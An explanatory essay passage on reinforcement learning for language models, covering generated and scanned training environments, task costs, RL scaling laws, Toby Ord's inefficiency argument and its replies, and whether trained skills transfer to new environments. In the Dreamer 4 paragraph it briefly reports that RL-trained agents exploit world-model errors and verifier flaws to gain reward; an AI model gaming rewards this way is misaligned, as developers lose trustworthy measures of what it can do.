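A learned world model can replace the program code. Genie 3 could generate a warehouse with a spill on the floor for an agent to practise in, though only for a few minutes at a time. Scoring is also difficult because a generated world consists of moving images, with no database for a verifier to check, so another model has to judge from the images what happened. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that programmers can test whether a coded environment is correct, but can't easily do this for one made of video.

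Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, shows that practice in a generated world can work. It learned a world model of the game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then trained an agent by RL entirely inside that model. In the real game, the agent mined diamonds in fewer than 1% of attempts. Doing so takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Minecraft is a favourable case because its physics is simple and recordings are plentiful. Agents trained by RL also tend to exploit any error in the world model that leads to reward, much as they exploit flaws in a verifier.

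Robotics developers can build a training environment by scanning a real place, such as a kitchen, with a phone and turning the scan into a three-dimensional model. A simulated robot then practises opening the drawers thousands of times before the real one tries. RialTo, a system from 2024, works roughly this way and made robots better at coping with moved objects and other disturbances. The scan captures shapes and colours, but not how heavy a drawer is or how much it sticks, so engineers have to guess those values or vary them at random during practice. They can check a simulation by comparing its movements with recorded ones. Genie Envisioner, which presents a world model for robots, measures how far a generated path strays from a recorded one in space and, separately, whether the movements happen in the same order and rhythm.

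### Would better environments cause a jump?

Before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually had to fine-tune a model for each new task. GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Barnett and colleagues argued in June 2025 that RL was still at the earlier stage, because developers trained models on a few narrow environments and the resulting skills broke down outside them. They also argued that training across thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

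Mechanize estimated the scale required from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained on roughly 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years of nonstop work. Using as much computing power for RL as for pretraining would require about a thousand times more work, which Mechanize rounded to 10,000 years, similar to the human effort behind Grand Theft Auto V. Mechanize has a stake in this argument because it sells environments to the leading labs.

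Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed that environments would matter a good deal but did not expect them to break the trend. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he argued that companies had been acquiring better environments through late 2024 and 2025, and that this already explained a substantial part of the progress people were extrapolating from. In his view, steady trends in AI are made of many hard-won advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Environments would cause a jump only if companies had neglected them so badly that a dollar moved there bought far more progress than it did elsewhere, and he saw little public evidence of that. Kourabi and Patel's history fits his account. They report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of gains came from RL and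 other post-training.

As of late 2026, Greenblatt has been closer to right about the jump, and Mechanize has been closer to right about where developers would put their effort. DeepSeek, for example, attributed V4.1-Flash's gains from RL to its tasks and environments. But the returns look gradual. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes daVinci-Env, a set of more than 45,000 coding environments, on which performance rose log-linearly with the number of environments. Each doubling adds about the same number of points, so each further point takes more additional environments than the last. A benchmark of software repairs could miss a sudden gain in generality, because detecting one requires tests on unfamiliar kinds of task. Even so, the best models are still too uneven across ordinary professional work to fit the GPT-3 comparison.

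Greenblatt was too cautious about two other things. He guessed that AI might need around three years before it could build high-quality environments mostly by itself. Within about a year, AI agents were building them by the thousand, though not yet reliably. He also cited a simple extrapolation in which AI would manage half of all month-long, easily checked tasks in three years. On MirrorCode, which suits AI unusually well, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% by mid-2026, as The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports. The best models of a year before would have scored about 30%, according to Import AI (2026). If progress has been faster than that extrapolation, environments are only one possible cause, because developers were also enlarging their pretraining and RL runs over the same months.

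### The cost of one task

How much a developer should spend on building a task depends on how much computing power it will use to train on that task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected a rollout to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. They priced tokens at $15 per million, the rate xAI then charged for Grok 4, because a developer that uses its chips for training gives up that income. At that price, one rollout costs $7.50. With 64 rollouts per task, a training run costs $480 per task, and using the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400.

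Mechanize took its figure of 64 attempts per question from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's report gives 16, which would cut the total to $600. A group of 64 is still reasonable for hard tasks, since several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Greenblatt's estimate for a hard programming task is much lower, at $0.10 to $1 per attempt and 100 to 1,000 attempts. He has since explained that many tasks are shorter than Mechanize assumed, and that customers can pay three times what the computing costs the developer.

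| Estimate | One rollout | Rollouts in all | Computing per task | Loss if a fault wastes a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 | $600 |
| The same, with groups of 16 | $7.50 | 80 | $600 | $150 |
| Greenblatt, high end | $1.00 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $250 |
| Greenblatt, low end | $0.10 | 100 | $10 | $2.50 |

If training on a task costs $2,400, a fault that spoils a quarter of the training wastes $600, so a developer could pay an engineer for several hours to find it and still save money. If training costs $10, it would be cheaper to discard the task and generate another. Erdil and colleagues conclude that a $100 task is a false economy, and predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Greenblatt also thinks it could be reasonable to spend about as much on building a task as on training with it, but he expects actual spending on environments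 to be closer to a tenth of spending on computing, because companies can buy more chips more easily than they can organise more skilled people.

Actual prices are between the two predictions. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, though an especially complex programming task can cost $20,000. Mechanize's tasks must cost more than most to make. It advertises a base salary of $350,000, and an engineer spends a week on each task, which comes to nearly $7,000 before bonuses or overheads. A seller can recover that cost by selling one task to several labs, or by charging four to five times as much for exclusive use.

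At these prices, building tasks by hand cannot easily supply the volume Mechanize wants. Ten thousand years of nonstop work is about 88 million hours, or 2.2 million tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. At $2,000 each, they would cost $4.4 billion. Developers may also replace a task with something harder once a model passes it about 70% of the time. The expense and turnover are a strong reason to automate at least part of the work, through replication or AI-written environments, despite their faults.

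The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, the largest reported budget for them. Anthropic has not published what it spent. Barber and Denain compare that figure with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. Individual contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. The sums were still growing in October 2026, when the training company micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on company data to build practice environments, as Stanciuc reports.

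### What simulation leaves out

A model trained in a simulation learns the simulation, including its builders' mistakes. The gap between simulation and reality can be almost zero for software, because a container running Linux uses the real operating system. The gap is larger for a copied website, because the original keeps changing and may block agents altogether, as Amazon does with most of them. It is still larger for robots, since small errors in simulated friction or weight can make a robot drop a cup that it held securely in the simulation. People are the hardest to simulate. A simulated customer is usually another language model, which may be more patient and easier to persuade than a real customer. Sutton, who doubts the whole approach, argues that the world is massively more complex than any simulator and wants agents to keep learning after deployment instead.

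Long jobs are a separate problem. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether training an AI for month-long work would require environments that last a month. Programming environments don't have to last that long, since Claude Opus 4.7 did weeks of human work on gotree in 14 hours. But RL needs many attempts. At $251 each, 64 attempts at gotree would cost about $16,000. A single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600, so 64 runs would cost about $166,000. Time is as serious a limit as money. Even a short training run of 100 updates would last more than five years if each update had to wait for a 19-day rollout. Developers can shorten this by overlapping rollouts or by training on pieces of a job, but a piece may leave out what makes the whole job hard, such as dealing in month three with the consequences of a decision made in week one.

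Some long jobs cannot be sped up in simulation unless the simulator already contains the answer. A simulated market could show within minutes how shoppers respond to a new product, but only if its builders already knew how shoppers respond. The same is true of a drug trial or a new teaching method. In these cases, developers lack knowledge of the world, and building more environments would not provide it.

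Nobody can reliably score some kinds of work. The startup Paper Instruments is trying to extend RL to such work, including legal chronologies and investment memos, by writing a separate reward for each task. Its *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) reports an average gain of 4.1 points over the base model on six benchmarks of office work. But the method works only as far as someone can write down what a good memo contains, and it may take years to find out whether the investment was wise. Barnett and colleagues expect the same limit for replication training, which could produce AI that completes very complex software from a precise design but is not competent at high-level management or at planning outside software.

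## How performance grows with reinforcement learning compute

A developer with enough good tasks still has to decide how much computing power to spend on them. For pretraining, developers rely on scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs that predict the results of larger ones. Researchers had fitted a few such laws to game-playing agents, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts, but RL on language models had no comparable method. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed an S-shaped curve:

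$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$C$ is the amount of compute used for RL, and $R(C)$ is the model's average pass rate on problems kept out of training. $R_0$ is the pass rate before RL begins. $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of compute at which the model reaches half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs.

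A hypothetical model with $R_0 = 0.30$, $A = 0.70$ and $B = 1$ scores 0.50 at $C_{\text{mid}}$, halfway between $R_0$ and $A$. With ten times as much compute it scores 0.30 + 0.40/1.1, or 0.66, and with a hundred times as much it scores 0.70 after rounding. The first tenfold increase adds 16 points and the second adds about 3. If $B$ were 2, the model would score about 0.70 at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ instead of a hundred, but its ceiling would be the same.

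### What raised the ceiling and what only saved time

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training, and every 100 training steps the model made 16 attempts at each one. They first compared design choices in short runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. Finally, they ran tests of 16,000 GPU-hours, each of which undid one of the recipe's choices.

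The curve predicted the later part of these runs well. A fit to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely matched the next 8,000. In the largest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 100,000. On a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the score at 45,000. These forecasts are useful to a developer deciding whether to let a run continue, but each extends to less than three times the compute used for the fit.

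In direct comparisons, larger batches raised the ceiling, as did letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. A larger model, Scout, passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute. Two newer versions of the training objective also beat a popular variant of GRPO. The most surprising gain came from calculating the network's last layer at higher precision, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. One program generates the rollouts and another updates the weights, and tiny rounding differences make them compute different probabilities for the same token. The higher precision reduced this mismatch.

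Other choices mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. These included how the training program averages the loss over tokens and how it scales the advantages. Letting the rollout program keep working while the training program updates the weights also saved a lot of time, because fewer chips sat idle.

The division between ceiling and speed is not strict. When Khatri and colleagues removed single components from the finished recipe, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model at that stage, probably because other parts of the recipe had already made training stable. The versions differed mainly in steepness. For example, the exponent $B$ was 2.01 with the team's preferred objective and 1.77 with the older one. Repeated runs of the same recipe varied by about 0.02 in the ceiling, so differences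 of that size between recipes are weak evidence that one has a higher ceiling.

Short experiments can also be misleading. Small batches and short responses both performed better at first, but larger batches and longer responses overtook them later in training. A laboratory that could run only short experiments would have chosen the settings with the lower ceiling unless it had fitted the curves.

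### A straight line for shorter runs

In 2026, several groups used a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b\,\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at some reference amount of computing $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $b$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports this kind of growth on the model's training tasks, with training steps as the measure of computing. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derived the line from the S-curve by taking its slope at one point. They preferred it because most of their runs stopped long before the curve levelled off, and a run that never approaches its ceiling cannot reveal where the ceiling is.

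The invented model shows why the two laws are hard to tell apart. The straight line tangent to its S-curve at the midpoint rises by 0.23 for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Computing, relative to the midpoint | Score on the S-curve | Score on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

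The line and the curve agree to within a third of a point between half and twice the midpoint compute. At ten times the midpoint, the line is above the ceiling.

Cheng and colleagues tested both laws in October 2026 on two RL runs with the same 14-billion-parameter base model. They fitted the laws to the first 200 training steps, which both matched almost perfectly, and then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. In the later steps, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The run trained on mathematics and code levelled off, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts for mathematics and for the average of all benchmarks stayed accurate up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but forecasts for coding and planning were erratic.

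Their theoretical work supports the same conclusion. In a simplified model where RL shifts probability from failing strategies to working ones, they proved that both laws are good approximations over a limited range, with an error that can grow as the square of the range. A good fit to past results is therefore weak evidence about how a run ten times as long will perform.

### What a ceiling on one set of tasks means

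The ceiling $A$ depends on the model, the set of problems and the training recipe. Higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 without giving the model any new mathematics or parameters. The lower ceiling was caused by a fault in the training software, so a forecaster who took it for the limit of the model's ability would have been wrong.

A finished RL run can leave some of a model's ability unused. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) merged the weights of two saved versions of a model from the same run. One was more accurate, and the other was competitive but gave shorter answers. Without further training, the merged model did better than any version from the run.

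Tests also have maximum scores, which ability does not. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect mathematician will score only about 95%. If a model reaches 100%, the developer needs harder problems, which start a new curve. A ceiling would be more worrying if larger models and better recipes all levelled off at the same score on a sound test, because that would suggest the method cannot find the remaining solutions. Khatri and colleagues found the opposite, at least up to the size of Scout.

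In the small-batch runs, the pass rate on problems held out from the training set kept improving after scores on separate benchmarks had stalled. A rising curve can therefore also mislead, because gains on one collection of problems may not carry over to other tests.

### Ord's case that RL is inefficient

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that RL would soon become too expensive to scale. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he supports this partly by comparing how much information a model can learn from each token in pretraining and in RL.

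A verifier that returns only pass or fail gives at most one bit, the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If the model passes with probability $p$, the average information in the result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The pass/fail result of a rollout carries 1 bit of information when the model passes half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it passes 1% of the time, because failure is then the expected result. These figures don't depend on the rollout's length, so a rollout of 10,000 tokens gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, and one of a million tokens gives at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord estimates that a pretraining token carries up to 16 bits at the start of training and about 3 bits for most of it. Overall, he estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining.

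*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi's report on two of its models, gives figures of about 25,000 rollouts and roughly 3 billion tokens for each reinforcement learning step. If each rollout were scored only as pass or fail, a step would supply at most 25,000 bits of information, or about three kilobytes. Pretraining on the same number of tokens, at 3 bits per token, would supply about 360,000 times as much.

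The other part of Ord's case, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, comes from OpenAI's published charts of o1's scores on the AIME mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 is consistent with this, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

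Ord then made a rougher estimate for general ability. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Other researchers estimate that matching the gain from one such step with longer thinking takes about 1,000 times as much compute per answer. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as longer thinking does for the same gain, Ord concluded that matching one GPT-sized step would take about a million times as much RL compute.

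Early increases in RL compute still added little to total training compute because RL started from so little. If RL compute grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5, and after that the total grows almost as fast as RL compute. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought the other leading labs were probably not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

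### The replies

Some bits of training information are more useful for a given task than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay whose author first agreed with Ord, notes that RL often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. Most of what a model learns from predicting web text has little to do with fixing a broken program, for example, while a pass or a fail bears directly on that task. The essay describes RL's signal as tiny but almost all relevant, whereas pretraining provides a huge signal with even more noise for any particular task.

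The pass-or-fail results of all the attempts by DeepSeek's R1-Zero contained at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, yet its AIME score rose about fivefold. The number of bits therefore does not predict how much a model will improve. Ord had allowed for this, noting that some bits are worth very little, such as those that record the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts usually works less well than RL, even though fine-tuning computes a loss on every token. The model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information in them is which attempts passed, and RL receives that too. RL also learns from the failed attempts, which this kind of fine-tuning discards. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for the essay's conclusion that the extra signal from a per-token loss is mostly noise.

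The essay accepts much of Ord's argument. A few bits of information are enough only when the model is already close to the desired behaviour, so they could not teach it language from scratch. For the same reason, developers now train models on examples of agents at work after ordinary pretraining and before RL.

Developers can also get more than one bit from a rollout. Ord mentions partial credit, though he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Xiaomi had a grader compare the 16 solutions to each task, so two programs that passed the same tests could still earn different rewards. The grading used 12.7% of the RL compute for its larger model. Xiaomi also enlarged its batches and added environments in the same run, so we can't tell from the final scores how much the finer grading contributed. Distillation from specialist models also gives denser feedback, but developers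 must first train the specialists with RL.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) challenges the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI published the o1 charts without numbers on the horizontal axes, and Ord read the slopes from a handful of points. Better algorithms can also steepen the slope. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL climbed more than twice as steeply as GRPO in Khatri and colleagues' comparison, though with far less compute than OpenAI used.

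These estimates are very sensitive to the slope because it acts on the exponent. If the slope doubles, a gain that needed 10,000 times as much compute needs only 100 times as much, and the estimate for a GPT-sized step falls from a millionfold to a thousandfold. An error in the other direction would be just as large. Ord's estimates extend a straight line across four to six tenfold increases in compute, but Cheng and colleagues found that such lines can fail before compute has doubled. He may be right about the direction, but the numbers are too uncertain to show that RL has reached its limit.

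Ord also worried that models trained by RL get much of their gain from thinking longer, which costs money with every use. Epoch AI agrees that extra thinking is often a cheaper way to improve results than extra RL, but replies that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, for instance, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at around a third of the cost. A given level of ability therefore soon becomes cheap, but users who want the best available model still have to pay for its long answers.

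### How much computing goes to RL

Frontier labs rarely publish RL's share of their training compute, so this comparison mixes disclosures with outside estimates. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that post-training used about 5% as much compute as pretraining at Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, and probably less than 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By contrast, *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used more compute on post-training than had gone into pretraining the base model. Cursor used 20 times as much RL as for its previous model, which had the same base.

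Xiaomi reports that RL on MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost $2.6 million, but does not give RL's share of the total. The model has 42 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining. If Xiaomi used Nvidia H800s at $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining would have cost $12 million to $28 million, and RL between 9% and 21% as much. This estimate could change considerably if Xiaomi's actual prices or hardware were different.

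| Model | RL or post-training compared with pretraining | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably under 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Qwen models | About 5% | Estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | About 9% to 21% of the cost | Calculated from *MiMo-V2.6* |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | xAI's chart, as read by Ord |
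| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Cursor |

Comparisons between RL and pretraining compute depend on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or operations. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5% to 20% of peak speed during RL, because generating text one token at a time uses them inefficiently. A GPU-hour of RL therefore yields perhaps half as many operations as a GPU-hour of pretraining.

By these figures, RL compute has more room to grow than Ord expected. A developer whose RL compute is 5% of its pretraining compute can increase RL tenfold while raising its total training compute by only 43%. If Kourabi and Patel are right about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google was much further from using equal compute for RL and pretraining than Ord supposed, although it used more post-training for Gemini 3.

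The gains have also continued. During RL, Xiaomi's larger model rose from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. The smaller model rose from 48.7 to 65.7, well above the larger model's starting score, for $0.9 million. Cursor found that its model kept improving on its internal coding benchmark after RL compute had exceeded pretraining compute, most of all on difficult problems. These continued gains do not refute Ord's prediction that further gains would become expensive. A company can also afford a high ratio of RL to pretraining compute when somebody else has paid for the pretraining, as Cursor did when it built its next model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5.

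The best share probably depends on how large the whole budget is. Shen and colleagues studied this with small language models that learned chess from records of human games and then practised puzzles by RL. They combined the straight-line law with a scaling law for pretraining:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}).$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error after pretraining, $N$ its number of parameters and $T$ the number of pretraining tokens. Models with lower error scored higher after RL, and models pretrained on more tokens gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. According to the fitted law, the best share of all training compute to use for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. RL compute would then equal 25% and 39% of pretraining compute, well above most published figures.

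Chess puzzles have exact answers and the models were tiny, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models. The link between pretraining and RL is better supported. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, and Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining error led to better RL results at Cursor. Better pretraining seems to make RL's slope steeper, whereas Ord's calculation uses a fixed slope. The same evidence counts against relying on RL alone, since the gains from RL depend on continued work on pretraining.

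It is unclear how much RL contributed to the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI stayed on one base model for 18 months, but Kourabi and Patel say it has since fixed its problems with pretraining, so its later gains could come from either pretraining or RL.

Ord explains RL's success by arguing that it teaches narrow skills deeply but provides too little information to teach broad ones. The essay replying to him accepts his count of bits and agrees that the gains are narrow. Meta reports that, with more RL, Muse Spark improved smoothly on tasks it had not trained on. This is evidence against the strictest version of the view that RL's gains are narrow, but those tasks may still closely resemble the ones it practised.

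## Whether trained skills carry over to new tasks

If RL teaches only narrow skills, as Ord argues, it cannot lead to AGI by itself, because developers cannot build an environment for every job. A hospital's billing software is private, tax rules change every year, and some future tasks do not exist yet. The RL route therefore depends on whether practice in simulated environments improves a model's work on tasks that nobody has simulated.

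### Harder tasks, new tasks and new rules

Suppose a model has learned to repair Linux servers when a single fault stops a web service from starting. Repairing a server with three faults is a harder task in the same environment. Setting up a mail server with the same shell commands is a new task under the same rules. Correcting an invoice in accounting software is a task in a new environment with different rules, because the commands the model learned do not exist there.

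Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, define an environment by its rules: which actions are possible, how they change the situation, what the agent observes and what feedback it receives. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting point and a verifier. To decide whether two environments $E$ and $E'$ really differ, they compare what an agent would experience in each:

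$$d(E,E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\ P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big).$$

Here $z_{1:H}$ is the record of the agent's observations, actions and feedback over $H$ steps, $\Pi$ is a set of ways of acting, and $D$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. The formula takes the largest difference that any way of acting in $\Pi$ reveals. If the result is zero, no agent acting in any of these ways could tell the environments apart. A thousand web shops with identical pages but no code in common would therefore count as one environment.

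Zhang and colleagues argue that agents will learn to handle unfamiliar rules only by training under many different sets of rules. They do not test this, but several experiments from 2026 are relevant.

### Large gains at home, small gains elsewhere

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in five text environments. The agent looks for a product that fits a description in WebShop, answers questions using a search engine in SearchQA, crafts Minecraft items in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld and moves around a grid world in BabyAI.

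Skills carried over well to harder tasks in the same environment. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.4 after training on the hard tasks themselves. On SearchQA, training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1, and training on hard questions raised it to 27.0.

Transfer between environments was much weaker. The table gives the larger model's scores after training in one environment at a time.

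| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the larger model gained 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3.

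Some individual effects are much larger than the averages suggest. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points because both tasks reward good searching. The untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the trained one picked out the key details. Training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score by almost two thirds. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to rely on this list, which WebShop does not provide.

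Training a model in a second environment barely lowered its score in the first. A model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, while its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Models trained in all five environments one after another did about as well as models trained on a mixture. Developers can therefore keep adding environments to widen what a model can do, but this does not help with tasks that have no training environment.

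### Practice that makes a model worse elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses where Xi and colleagues had mostly found small gains. They tested Llama-3.1-8B in four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The untrained model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations there and on its own attempts in WebShop and ALFWorld. They then applied RL in each environment separately and tested the resulting model in the other three, where all twelve scores fell.

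The model's success rate in SciWorld fell from 18.0% to 13.0% after training on Sokoban, 10.0% after ALFWorld and 13.8% after WebShop. ALFWorld caused the largest drop even though it has rooms and objects to handle, much as SciWorld does, while Sokoban looks nothing like a laboratory. Sokoban "transferred better" than ALFWorld only in the sense that it lowered the success rate less.

Liu and colleagues suggest that two other properties matter more than realism. One is how much information the agent has to read at each step, measured in characters (Sokoban averages 3,114 and ALFWorld 1,572). The other is how much planning a task requires, measured by the average length of an attempt. Sokoban and SciWorld were high on planning and fairly high on information, and training in them did the least damage overall. The researchers acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish a pattern,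 so they also changed one property directly. In half the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to what the agent read, such as the colour of a wall. With the fine-tuned starting model, this raised the combined score in unseen environments by 6% to 33%, depending on the training environment. After WebShop training with the extra details, the model scored 25.8% in ALFWorld, against 17.0% without them and 21.9% before any RL. This may be because a model that has to ignore irrelevant details relies less on features specific to one environment.

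The initial fine-tuning also affected how much training on one task harmed performance on another. Sokoban training cut the WebShop success rate by 56% in a model without this fine-tuning but by only 11% in a model with it. The fine-tuning had covered WebShop but not Sokoban, and Sokoban scores became more fragile. Fine-tuning on examples from many fields before RL can therefore protect the skills those examples cover while making others more fragile.

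The two studies may have found opposite effects because they started with different models. Liu and colleagues' model had already trained on some of the test environments, so its scores had more room to fall. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse. A developer therefore cannot assume that an environment that helped one model will help another.

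### More variety for the same amount of practice

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation*, held the number of problems fixed and varied the number of environments. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 problems from a single environment, where it had to write a program from a description and examples. They trained another on 5,000 of these problems and 5,000 from each of three other environments, where it had to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or find an input that makes a test fail.

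The version with varied training did better on mathematics, which neither version had practised. On new programming problems, it did slightly worse with one attempt but better with ten. Adding more problems of the same kind helped much less, with little improvement when a set of real contest problems grew from 25,000 to 81,000. This is good evidence that variety helps, but the new tasks were fairly similar to the training tasks. All four environments involve small programs with exact answers, and the mathematics tests have exact answers too.

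The software around the agent, or scaffold, is another source of variety. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) split the scaffold, which they call a harness, into five components: the system prompt, the tools, the form of the observations, the handling of past context and the workflow. With three versions of each component, there are $3^5 = 243$ possible scaffolds. The researchers chose 18 for training so that, for any two components, each of the nine pairings of their versions appeared exactly twice.

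They then trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on office-style tasks, either in one scaffold or across the 18.

| Training | In the original scaffold | In 18 unseen scaffolds | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scaffold | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 scaffolds | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The model trained in one scaffold scored almost 12 points lower when only the scaffold, the software around the model, changed. Training across 18 scaffolds nearly eliminated this loss and lowered the score in the original scaffold by 0.2 points. But the unseen scaffolds were new combinations of familiar parts. Anthropic's Claude Code, which the researchers did not build, is a more demanding test, and there the advantage of training across scaffolds shrank to 3.6 points. Variety alone is also not enough, since a smaller model trained on all 243 scaffolds did worse than one trained on the selected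 18 with the same budget.

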